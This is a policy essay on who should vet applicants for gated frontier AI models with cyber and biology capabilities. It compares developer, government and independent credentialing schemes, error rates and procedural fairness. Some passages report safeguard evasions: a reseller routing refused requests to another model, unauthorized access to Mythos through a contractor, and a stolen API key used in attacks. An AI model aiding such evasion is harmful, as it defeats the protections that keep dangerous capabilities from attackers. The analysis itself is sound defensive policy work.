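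It is unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when Claude answers a question from someone in Paris, because the model stays on a server and only text crosses the border. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats the issue as unsettled. Export-control experts told Reuters, in a story carried by the Miami Herald, that the regulations do not cover remote access. On 18 June, House members asked the Commerce Department to identify every legal power it was relying on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Kessler later told the House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law did not require one. Anthropic objected but complied, and the restrictions ended after talks between the two sides, which left the legal question open.

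Supporters of government vetting can reply that Congress could pass a clearer law. It would probably have to, since Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without one. Anthropic, itself a developer, wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues.

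But the power to block a model is different from the power to choose its users. Congress could let the president block models in an emergency and still leave Anthropic to decide whether Joan Pruitt's six-person firm may use its models to write exploits. A law that let the government choose users would also have to set eligibility criteria, or name an agency to write them, and fund staff to read the applications.

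### Staff and speed

Those people would need technical knowledge, and the government has some. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, and US officials helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. Yet the administration has not made full use of the centre. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites unnamed sources who say officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews while they carried out the executive order. It also describes a fight inside the White House over who should do the testing.

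Money is another problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear which organisations should do the technical work. The Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in the coming year. The order does call for hiring more cybersecurity specialists, which may help in time. Semafor attributes the secrecy about the framework to the fact that the government does not yet have much of a testing method.

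A shortage of model testers would matter less if the government only vetted users. Federal agencies already run background checks for security clearances, and checking whether a firm has hidden foreign owners doesn't require knowledge of machine learning. Judging whether a firm needs an exploit-writing model for its work requires some expertise, but an agency could hire outside testers to advise it.

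The government took Fable and Mythos away from everyone in an evening, but then needed two weeks to approve a list of users for Mythos and 18 days to clear both models fully. Within two days of the directive, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had asked it to lift the restrictions. They evidently thought the delay hurt defence more than it protected anyone. They were not a neutral sample, since they chose to sign, but they do represent the users a vetting scheme is supposed to serve.

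OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited preview and the reported green light. That isn't long compared with the limits developers have set themselves, since Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public altogether. The wait is easier to defend if officials find problems during it, but they have published no findings that would let outsiders judge. There is hardly any evidence on how long individual applicants wait, since Specialized Access has no target time for decisions.

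### Political motive

The government had quarrelled with Anthropic before it restricted the company's models. Anthropic wanted extra limits on military use of its AI, contract talks with the Pentagon collapsed, and in March the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026) presents the June directive as a continuation of that dispute. A day after the directive, David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, publicly accused Anthropic of recklessness.

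There is evidence against this explanation too. OpenAI had signed its own contract with the Pentagon, and the administration still asked it to hold back GPT-5.6. Sacks soon warned that limiting access to the best American models put the country's AI strategy at risk, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), so the president's circle had no agreed position to enforce. Officials also lifted the restrictions within three weeks. But the administration gave Anthropic a legal order and OpenAI a request, and it has not explained the difference. A real security worry and a grudge may both have influenced its decisions.

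The danger exists whatever Lutnick intended in June. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that an administration that can block a developer's revenue can extract concessions. It could first ask for safer models and later for control over their answers. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while excluding the Democratic National Committee. No one has reported anything like this, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because the framework is unpublished and the partners are unnamed.

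Defenders of government vetting can fairly answer that companies also have favourites, and that governments have long licensed dangerous things without granting licences only to their friends. Those licensing systems generally work under a statute, with published criteria and career staff who stay when the president changes. The US arrangements of 2026 rely instead on an executive order that the next president could revoke and a framework that applicants cannot read.

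## The case for independent credentialing bodies

Anthropic publishes its criteria but can turn away a firm that meets them. The US government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners. An independent body could publish its criteria, treat applicants alike and issue one credential that every developer accepts. If it neither sells the model nor governs the country, it gains nothing by favouring a big customer or shutting out a political opponent.

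The members of a professional body also know the work. An experienced penetration tester reading Joan Pruitt's redacted report could probably tell whether she broke into her client's network or only ran a scanner. Developers and agencies could hire such testers, but the profession already has them and examines newcomers.

Some applicants would also trust an independent body more than a government. Carter and Butchello interviewed developers, funders and other experts for *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit. Some interviewees warned that some foreign users would find it hard to take part if a US national laboratory ran the platform for accessing these tools. One said scientists might hesitate to identify themselves, in case their research interests made them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Having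 a nonprofit run the platform would not remove that fear if officials could demand its records, but the nonprofit would not control the scientists' grants.

### Proposals

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes two changes to the system that Executive Order 14409 set up. First, after consulting the NSA and CISA, NIST would publish "function-based" criteria for trusted partners, such as the contribution to critical infrastructure described earlier. Second, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as the independent assessors in the FedRAMP-style system, where federal agencies make the final decision. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements with their federal sponsors restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers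 for money. Liu accepts that another assessor adds time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centres already have the contracts, secure buildings and staff.

This is only a small step towards independent vetting of users. The research centres would judge models rather than the people applying to use them, and NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June restrictions on Anthropic. But published criteria would help no matter who did the vetting, because a rejected firm could point to the ones it met.

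*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, recommends promoting low-risk cyber capabilities widely, managing access to riskier ones, and denying the most dangerous to all but a few defenders. It ranks defenders for access by how securely they can use a tool and how much other people depend on them. One of its example schemes would let many security researchers use exploit-writing models under technical controls. In another, the operator of a very powerful system would keep it almost entirely to itself and run test attacks for other organisations as a service.

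Ranking defenders by their importance can conflict with ranking them by their security. A small water utility may be essential to a town but have nobody who can secure an AI model. Criteria that emphasise security would exclude the utility, while criteria that emphasise importance would give it a model that may leak. The test-attack service is one solution, since the utility gets the results without holding the tool. The paper is a guide for developers and leaves the choice to them, but a credentialing body could rank applicants the same way.

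In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market for regulation. A government would set the outcomes it wanted and license several private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checked their results and withdrew the licences of those that failed.

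Clark and Hadfield had AI companies in mind, but their scheme could also cover the vetting of users. A government might set a maximum rate of wrongful admissions and a maximum wait, then let two licensed vetters try different methods. Wrongful admissions would be hard to count, though. An approved user who quietly sells an exploit to a criminal may never be detected, so a careless vetter could go on reporting excellent results.

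A related idea entered US politics in 2026, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that brokers pay for and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. An essay in Lawfare traces the idea from its author's proposal in April to a version Google published in June. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that developers would give their models to up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. He hoped to have it running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The White House was soon reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

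Hassabis's proposed body would vet models, not the people who use them. FINRA examines and registers individual brokers and can bar them from the industry, so a closer copy of FINRA could issue credentials to users too.

### Sharing one decision among many developers

The most detailed recent plans for shared vetting come from biology. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) adapts the rules that require banks to check their customers. A researcher would apply through her university or company, which would confirm her identity, job and the purpose of her work. The organisation hosting the AI tool would keep a list of institutions it trusts to confirm these details. It would also screen the tool's outputs and watch for behaviour that didn't fit the stated purpose, such as a specialist in mitochondrial genomes generating sequences that resemble viral proteins.

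If a host withdrew someone's access for misuse, their name would go on a register that other hosts could see. An institution that kept vouching for people who misused their access could lose access for all its researchers, which gives a university a strong reason to be careful. But it also has a reason to vouch for its researchers, since its grants and publications may depend on the tool. Each host would still decide which institutions to trust, so one host could accept a researcher whom another would reject.

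Developers already have a channel through which they might share such a register. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has set up procedures for its members to share information about threats, and its *Progress Update* lists potential threat actors as something they may share.

Chew (2026), in *Know Your Researcher Bio*, built a prototype of a shared credential at a hackathon in April. It works as follows:

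1. A human reviewer examines the researcher's application and approves particular uses.
2. The issuer gives her a digitally signed credential listing those uses and an expiry date.
3. She presents it to an AI tool or a DNA synthesiser.
4. The tool checks the signature, whether it trusts the issuer, whether the credential is still valid, whether she is its real holder, and whether it covers her request.
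5. The tool applies its own rules and accepts her, refuses her or asks for a human review.

The tool never receives the applicant's file, and it denies her access if it can't get an up-to-date list of cancelled credentials. The prototype passed all 22 of its verification tests, but Chew invented every applicant and warns that the results don't show whether the system would classify real people correctly. Finding an issuer that developers trust seems harder than checking a credential. *BioTIER* (2026) notes that nobody has systematically deployed even checks of institutional affiliation for AI biosecurity.

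### Three working models

Other fields have been vetting people for dangerous or sensitive work for years. They divide the job in different ways.

| System | Who writes the criteria | Who checks | Who can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST accreditation | CREST | CREST's assessors and examiners | CREST |
| CHECK (UK) | The National Cyber Security Centre | The centre, with outside examiners and government clearance staff | The centre |
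| Select agent programme (US) | Congress and two federal departments | The FBI for people, the departments for laboratories | The departments |
| Genomic data at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | NIH, within limits set by the participants' consent | A data access committee | NIH |

In Britain, a nonprofit membership body called CREST accredits firms that sell penetration tests. Before granting full accreditation, CREST reviews a firm's services, security practices, staff competence and governance, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation*. A firm that isn't ready can join at a lower stage and has up to four years to reach full accreditation. Individual testers can take CREST's exams. Members agree to a code of conduct, and CREST can suspend or expel those who break it. An expelled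 firm loses clients but can stay in business, because firms may sell penetration tests without accreditation.

The British government wants more assurance before it lets anyone test its own systems. Under a scheme called CHECK, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approves firms to test government networks and critical infrastructure. Team leaders must pass a practical exam run by an outside body such as CREST and hold a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council. Testers also need a government security clearance. An AI developer could divide its vetting in the same way, with CREST or a similar body judging whether someone can do the work and the government checking whether they can be trusted with it.

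In the United States, the select agent programme controls who may possess dangerous organisms and toxins, such as Ebola virus and ricin. A laboratory registers with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture, names an official responsible for compliance, and submits to inspections. Everyone who will have access sends fingerprints and personal details to the FBI, which checks for disqualifying grounds that Congress has written into law, such as a conviction for a serious crime or illegal drug use. An approval lasts up to three years. It is partly portable, because a researcher who visits another registered laboratory can ask the programme to confirm her status there.

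For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability and keep doing so after they start work. Colleagues may notice a change in behaviour that a criminal record check would miss. The departments can revoke an approval, and the person who loses it can ask for a review.

This is a government system, but it divides the work so that the FBI doesn't have to understand virology and the laboratory doesn't have to search criminal records. It is also expensive. Dias and colleagues (2010) studied publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress tightened the rules, and found that the cost per published paper rose by a factor of roughly two to five. The rules may not explain all of that increase, since funding also surged after the 2001 anthrax attacks and new laboratories take time to produce results. Research in both fields still grew, and it did not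 become concentrated in a few gatekeeping institutions as some had feared.

**Genomic data.** People who give their DNA to research may consent only to certain uses, such as cancer research. When researchers deposit the data with NIH, their institution records these limits. A scientist who wants the data describes her project, and an official at her institution signs the request. A data access committee of NIH staff then checks whether the project fits the limits. She must renew her approval each year, and NIH can end it if she breaks the terms.

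The European Genome-phenome Archive stores data files, but a committee chosen by the institution that collected the data decides who can have them. The archive then carries out the committee's decision, as a developer would carry out an outside body's decision under delegated vetting.

The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards group, has designed a researcher passport that holds several digital "visas", each signed by a different issuer. A university can confirm a scientist's job in one visa, and a committee can record its approval for a dataset in another. The archive holding the data decides which issuers to trust. A security tester's passport could carry an exam result from CREST, confirmation of her job from her employer and a clearance from a government, without any of the three having to judge the whole person.

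But data access committees have an easier job than a vetter for AI models would. They check a project proposal against a consent form, while the vetter would have to judge what Pruitt will do with an exploit once she has it, which no document records.

### Who pays the vetter

An independent body needs money, and the obvious source is applicants' fees. This gives it a reason to approve applicants, especially if they can take their fees to a more lenient rival. CREST, which depends on the firms it accredits, describes its approach as self-regulation "aimed at enabling a functioning, successful market", according to *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms* (Poireault, 2026). Its members also contributed to its principles on the use of AI. CREST therefore has a conflict of interest, though this doesn't prove that it is lenient.

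The best evidence on how much such a conflict can matter comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions. The state regulator licensed the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 plants.

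The researchers left 240 randomly chosen plants under the old rules. They assigned auditors at random to the other 233, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants polluted less. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more honest under the new ones. This suggests that the main problem was the incentives rather than a few dishonest auditors.

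The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors and how much from their fear of a second measurement. It does show that government licensing in Gujarat, even with the threat of losing the licence, was not enough to keep auditors honest while the plants chose and paid them. This is a problem for Clark and Hadfield's proposal, in which companies would also choose and pay the private regulators that oversee them, and the government would be responsible for catching regulators that were too lenient.

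A credentialing body could copy most of Gujarat's pollution-audit reforms. Applicants would pay a flat fee into a common fund whether they passed or failed, and the fund would assign each of them a reviewer at random. A second team would recheck a sample of the reviews by phoning the client named in a reference or confirming a certificate with its issuer. The body could also submit invented applications with planted flaws and count how many its reviewers caught. These checks would improve the verification of documents more than the final judgement, because nobody can remeasure an applicant's intentions as an engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions.

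AI model testing has the same problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they have picked. It proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund assessors. A public grant could pay for vetting in the same way, although a body that depends on government grants is less independent of the government.

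### Skill and intent

Professional exams measure skill, and skill makes a dishonest tester more dangerous. The exams can also leak. In August 2020 The Register reported that notes for CREST exams had appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. NCC Group, a large British testing firm, acknowledged that some of its internal training material was among them.

The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, are the worst case for credentialing. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main laboratory for infectious diseases, had sent them. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a committee of the National Research Council later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an expert on anthrax vaccines whom any professional body would have certified.

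Checks on the purpose of the work help somewhat. Carter and Butchello suggest four levels of screening, with stricter checks for riskier tools. Anyone can use the safest tools without a check. At the second level, the reviewer confirms that the user has an email address and belongs to a relevant institution. At the third, the reviewer verifies the user's identity more thoroughly and looks for signs that the user is a working scientist, such as publications. At the fourth, the user must have a specific project, and the reviewer might ask for the grant documents or speak to a colleague who knows the plans. A criminal could forge the documents but would find it harder to get a colleague to vouch for the project.

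These checks also burden honest applicants. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria, because the usual signs of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. An independent body can have this bias as easily as a company can, and a professional association might also use strict criteria to shut out its members' competitors.

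No credential review can predict what someone will do a year later. Chew says that a signed credential does not remove the danger from insiders, from coercion or from people who change after the review. Anthropic's reviewers and federal officials can't predict these things either, so this is a weaker objection to independent bodies than it seems. Developers would still have to monitor how credential holders used their models, even though somebody else had approved them.

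### Whether such a body could start in time

The head start that Anthropic wanted to give defenders may last only months. A body that first has to raise money, hire reviewers, agree on criteria and win several developers' trust might not open until after it was most needed. Carter and Butchello's interviewees also expected an access platform for biological tools to be expensive to set up and maintain.

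Existing bodies can move faster. CREST published its principles on AI in March and added an optional AI module to its penetration-testing accreditation in July. By early September it had accredited ten firms, as Poireault reported in *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (2026). CREST took six months to go from principles to accredited firms, about as long as Anthropic took to go from Project Glasswing to its three-tier application system.

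The module certifies that a firm governs its use of AI responsibly, but not that the firm should have a model that writes exploits. CREST could assess that too, since it already examines the firm's staff and security. But ten firms is a small start, and even CREST's whole membership of roughly 700 is far smaller than the number of users Anthropic expects to need such models.

Biology has no obvious equivalent of CREST. The nearest candidates are organisations that already know the scientists they fund. CEPI, an international coalition that pays for vaccine development, plans to require stricter verification for users of the riskier capabilities on its AI platform. A developer could accept CEPI's approvals as evidence, much as Anthropic now accepts CREST accreditation, without waiting for a new institution. Scientists outside CEPI's network would need somewhere else to apply.

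## Who can tell a legitimate user from a dangerous one

Anyone who vets applicants for access to a restricted AI capability has to predict what strangers will do with it. Developers, governments and professional bodies each hold evidence that the others lack. But most of that evidence shows who applicants are or how skilled they are, and very little shows what they intend.

### What each vetter can know

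| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can establish | Its bearing on intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport and selfie | The developer, through an outside vendor | The applicant's name | None, though a named person is easier to prosecute |
| Job, certificates and published work | Employers and professional bodies | Skill, and a plausible reason to need the model | Weak |
| Criminal records and intelligence files | Governments | Past offences and hidden ties | Sometimes strong, but only for the few people on file |
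| Use of the model after approval | The developer | What the user actually asks for | Often the strongest, but it comes after access has begun |

A criminal can pass the ID and device checks that Anthropic and OpenAI use. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, applicants need a physical ID, not a photocopy or digital document. A vendor called Persona collects and stores the images. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI also uses Persona and considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

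An attacker can also have a good professional record. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group. The attacker claimed to have earned legitimate bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic invites bug bounty hunters to apply for Defense Access and reminds them to make their bounty profiles public, so those two payments could have helped an application from the attacker.

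In biology, even the user may not know what the work is for. Anthropic's report cites Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A reviewer who interviewed one of them would have met a sincere scientist with a respectable project, and only someone with intelligence about the institute could have seen the danger.

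The report also includes five recent cases of working scientists who used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. In one case, its automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to study how a virus might spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work could also lead to better vaccines. Anthropic investigated further partly because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute, and the request and the military link were more worrying together than either was alone.

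A user's affiliation alone is a poor guide to whether they are dangerous. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Developers have the advantage of seeing what users do. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, having found them through automated safeguards and investigations. But behaviour can mislead too. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering, the practice of taking software apart to see how it works. The company apologised and restored the account eleven days later. A human reviewer who worked in security might have recognised sooner that the work was legitimate.

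### How small error rates add up

Dangerous applicants are presumably rare, so even a good vetter will refuse many more harmless people than dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 10,000 applicants are dangerous, and that a vetter wrongly admits 5% of the dangerous applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones. On average it admits 0.5 dangerous applicants and refuses about 500 harmless ones, so about 98% of the people it refuses are harmless. Nobody knows the real error rates, and 5% may be optimistic for a vetter that has to judge intent from documents.

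Suppose five developers vet the same people independently, and each judges both dangerous and legitimate applicants correctly 95% of the time. A dangerous applicant who tries all five has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) of being accepted by at least one. A legitimate applicant has the same chance of being refused by at least one, which matters if that developer has the model she needs, but only about a 1 in 3 million chance (0.05^5) of being refused by all five.

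If the five developers accept one shared credential instead, both figures are 5%. Fewer dangerous people get access, but those who do can use all five developers' models, and about 500 legitimate people can use none of them.

To match the credential, which admits 5% of dangerous applicants, each of the five independent developers would have to admit only about 1% of them. With the same evidence, a developer could do this only by refusing more legitimate people. A credentialing body would also review one application where the developers would review five between them, so it could examine each one more closely for the same money.

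Some people do go from one developer to another. The virus research in Anthropic's report came through a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists from regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer set it up to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. These users evaded Anthropic's controls instead of applying for approval, but a rejected applicant has the same reason to try another developer.

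Applying repeatedly to a single developer, which Anthropic allows, raises the same problem. If Anthropic's reviewers had no record of earlier attempts, a dangerous applicant who applied five times would also have a 23% chance of being approved. Anthropic presumably keeps those records, but a second developer doesn't have them.

### When developers make the same mistakes

The 23% figure is right only if the developers' errors are independent, and they probably aren't. A forged passport that fools Persona may get past both Anthropic and OpenAI. If several developers check the same company registry or accept the same testing certificate, an error in either can mislead them all. A legitimate applicant whose name is misspelled in the registry could fail every developer's check.

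Suppose each of the five developers still has a 5% error rate, but half the time they all reach the same verdict because they rely on the same evidence. The other half of the time, they judge independently.

| Arrangement | Chance that a dangerous applicant gets in somewhere | Chance that a legitimate applicant gets in nowhere |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers with independent errors | 23% | About 1 in 3 million |
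| Five developers whose verdicts coincide half the time | 14% | 2.5% |
| One shared credential | 5% | 5% |

In the middle row, every gatekeeper rejects about 250 legitimate applicants. Having several gatekeepers is attractive mainly because an honest person rejected by one can try another, but correlated errors remove much of that benefit. Dangerous applicants still get in nearly three times as often as they would with a shared credential.

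Two developers that use the same vendor can still reach different decisions, because each applies its own criteria afterwards. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one user says they passed Persona's check but failed OpenAI's verification, while Anthropic's programme approved them instantly. This is one person's account and doesn't show which company was right, but the applicant did benefit from having a second developer to try.

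Separate systems also limit the damage when one fails. OpenAI, for example, corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual accounts the fault had affected. It apologised and told the account holders to reapply, without promising approval. In another forum post, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user reports having had access for more than a month before learning that they were ineligible under the new check. Affected users who also had approval from Anthropic could keep working. If both companies had relied on one credential, the same fault could have locked those users out of both.

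### Failures after approval

People can also gain access to a gated model without deceiving whoever vets its users. According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond a vendor's systems, The Next Web reported.

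These people had not applied to Project Glasswing, so stricter criteria for its members would not have kept them out. The failure involved someone whose job already brought them close to the model. A government or a professional body could make the same mistake by vetting an organisation but overlooking its suppliers. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* says the incident also reinforced the need for scrutiny, at a time when officials were opposing Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations.

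Thieves can also take over an approved user's account. Anthropic's report describes an attacker who stole a company's API key, a password that lets software use Claude, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Anthropic's security programme requires keys to be replaced weekly, which would have shortened that attack. The programme already bans such keys in its two upper tiers and will ban them in Defense Access from 15 December 2026.

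OpenAI has concentrated on logins. It announced in *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) that from June individual members with access to its most capable cyber models would have to stop using passwords. From 1 September they also needed a hardware passkey, according to Yubico (2026), which sells the devices. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October to comply. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems resist phishing, the use of fake messages or websites to steal login details.

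A hardware passkey is a small device containing a secret that never leaves it. When a member logs in, OpenAI's server sends a random challenge and the device uses the secret to sign it, so a fake login page captures nothing that a thief could use later. Passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager don't meet OpenAI's requirement. The rule makes it much harder to steal an approved account remotely, but it can't stop a member from lending someone the device or misusing the model.

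OpenAI's contracts give organisations a reason to watch their own staff. An approved organisation must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects that someone has misused its credentials. If misuse breaks the programme's terms and harms a third party, the organisation must cover what OpenAI owes as a result, and the usual limits on liability don't apply. This risk will probably make organisations more careful about which employees they give access to.

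No public case appears to show an approved user deliberately using a gated model to commit a crime. Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the cases involved Mythos or Fable, and it was a case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities.

This is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic was describing its own customers and chose which cases to publish. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and some of them may have been approved users, since approved security workers could already get relaxed safeguards on some versions of Sonnet and Opus. Few organisations have had Mythos for long. If 1 applicant in 1,000 is dangerous, as in the example above, even 200 organisations chosen at random would include only 0.2 dangerous ones on average, so we would expect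 no known cases even if the vetting worked badly.

### Pooling what the vetters know

Developers could tell each other whom they have refused. In the example, only 2% of the people a single developer refuses are dangerous. If two developers independently refuse the same person, the chance that she is dangerous rises to about 27%, and after three refusals it is about 87%. If all five developers judged every applicant independently and went with the majority, each error rate would fall from 5% to about 0.1%, and they would refuse about 12 legitimate applicants instead of 500.

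This works only if the developers decide before they see one another's answers. If the second developer refuses someone because the first one did, its refusal adds no information, and one mistaken refusal can lead every developer to turn the applicant away. An error by a vendor or registry that they all use has a similar effect. A shared refusal list would therefore be safest if developers used it as a reason to look more closely at an applicant, and most useful if it recorded the reason for each refusal. A forged certificate is a warning sign, but a developer should not treat a missing one the same way.

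Reports of confirmed misuse are better evidence. Anthropic shared its findings about the reseller platform with other affected developers and with governments. Yet the operator regained access within days and was soon using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. A list of banned names should work better for gated models, whose users have to prove who they are, than for ordinary subscriptions. But a banned user could still recruit a colleague with a clean record to apply.

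Developers could also send usage reports to a credentialing body or a security agency. A professional reviewer might recognise that an alarming request is routine work, while an agency might know that a harmless-looking laboratory belongs to a weapons programme. Both would need more than a user's name, and the details they need are sensitive. A penetration tester's records may reveal flaws that her client has not yet fixed, and a biologist's may contain unpublished research. An agency could also use such records for purposes unrelated to access.

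Anthropic promises applicants that it will share their identity data only with its fraud prevention partners or when the law requires it. It would have to change that promise to contribute to a shared refusal list, and in the example nearly everyone on the list would be innocent. A register limited to people who had lost access for misuse, like the one Feldman and colleagues propose for biology, would name far fewer innocent people. Each entry could include a short description and an expiry date, but no transcripts. In its published biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists' institutions and countries, because identifying people who might have done nothing wrong could expose them to harm.

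## Legitimacy, reasons and appeals

People say a vetter lacks legitimacy when it has no right to judge applicants, even if it judges them accurately, and also when it has that right but uses it badly. These problems need different remedies. A vetter has the right to decide if the people it affects have good reason to accept that it, rather than somebody else, makes the decision. It decides fairly if it tells applicants the rules, applies them evenly and corrects its mistakes. For example, a judge who takes bribes has the right to decide cases but decides them unfairly. A passer-by who listens to both sides of a dispute may be fair but has no right to impose a fine.

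### The right to decide

During a vaccine shortage, few people would let the manufacturer choose which towns to supply first, even if it chose well. People who think only a public authority may ration dangerous AI capabilities can make the same argument about a model that finds software flaws. If a hospital has to go without the model, its patients can vote out a government that made that decision, but not a developer.

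The opposing argument is that a company may choose its customers. A locksmith can refuse to teach a stranger to pick locks without proving that the stranger is a burglar. Anthropic could lawfully have kept Mythos to itself, so the people it turns away have not lost anything they had a right to. A law that forced a developer to serve someone it distrusted would also force it to take part in a harm it foresaw.

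But a right to withhold something from everyone does not include a right to hand it out on any basis. A hotel owner in the United States may close the hotel, but may not turn guests away because of their race. English common law went further and required innkeepers with a free room to take in any traveller who could pay, partly because a traveller at night had nowhere else to go. The developer's claim is likewise strong when a refused applicant can get a similar model elsewhere, and much weaker when only one or two companies have one.

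The claim for public authority also depends on officials getting their right to decide from the law. The White House insists that it does not approve releases, and it can't easily claim a right to ration the models while denying that it does so. In June, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group representing some leading AI companies, saw a "real need for a formal process", according to PYMNTS.

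A legislature could let developers refuse anyone they have reason to think dangerous, since developers run the models and would share the blame for an attack, but limit their other grounds for refusal. Developers and officials can treat applicants fairly without waiting for such a law.

### What a fair procedure needs

Joan Pruitt, the penetration tester with the six-person firm, needs six things from whoever vets her:

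- published criteria, so that she knows what evidence to collect
- notice of the decision
- reasons, so that she can correct an error or fill a gap
- an impartial reviewer, who took no part in the refusal
- a deadline, so that her client doesn't hire another firm while she waits
- a remedy, meaning that somebody can change a wrong decision

The table scores three existing arrangements against this list. It draws on what Anthropic and OpenAI tell applicants. The White House has not published its framework, so the table uses the text of the order in the Federal Register instead.

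| Requirement | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak Access, for individuals | US trusted partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Mostly. Detailed lists of evidence, but meeting them does not guarantee approval | Partly. Clear rules on age, payment plan and login security, but only general factors beyond those | No. A purpose, but no criteria |
| Notice | Yes, by email | Partly. A message on the website, and a notice when a change of plan or security settings ends access | No |
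| Reasons | No promise of any | Only for problems with plans or security settings | No |
| Impartial reviewer | No | No. Support staff cannot override a result | No |
| Deadline | Partly. Targets for the two lower tiers, none for the highest | No | No |
| Remedy | Partly. A new application after seven days | Partly. Another attempt, if the website offers one | No |

Anthropic has the best score, mainly because it helps applicants before they apply. It does less afterwards, since it does not promise to explain which evidence was weak. In October Anthropic listed five general grounds for refusing an organisation, including the risk that someone might divert the capability and the nature of the organisation's customers. The December version of its help page omits that list. Even with the list, Pruitt would have to guess which ground applied to her.

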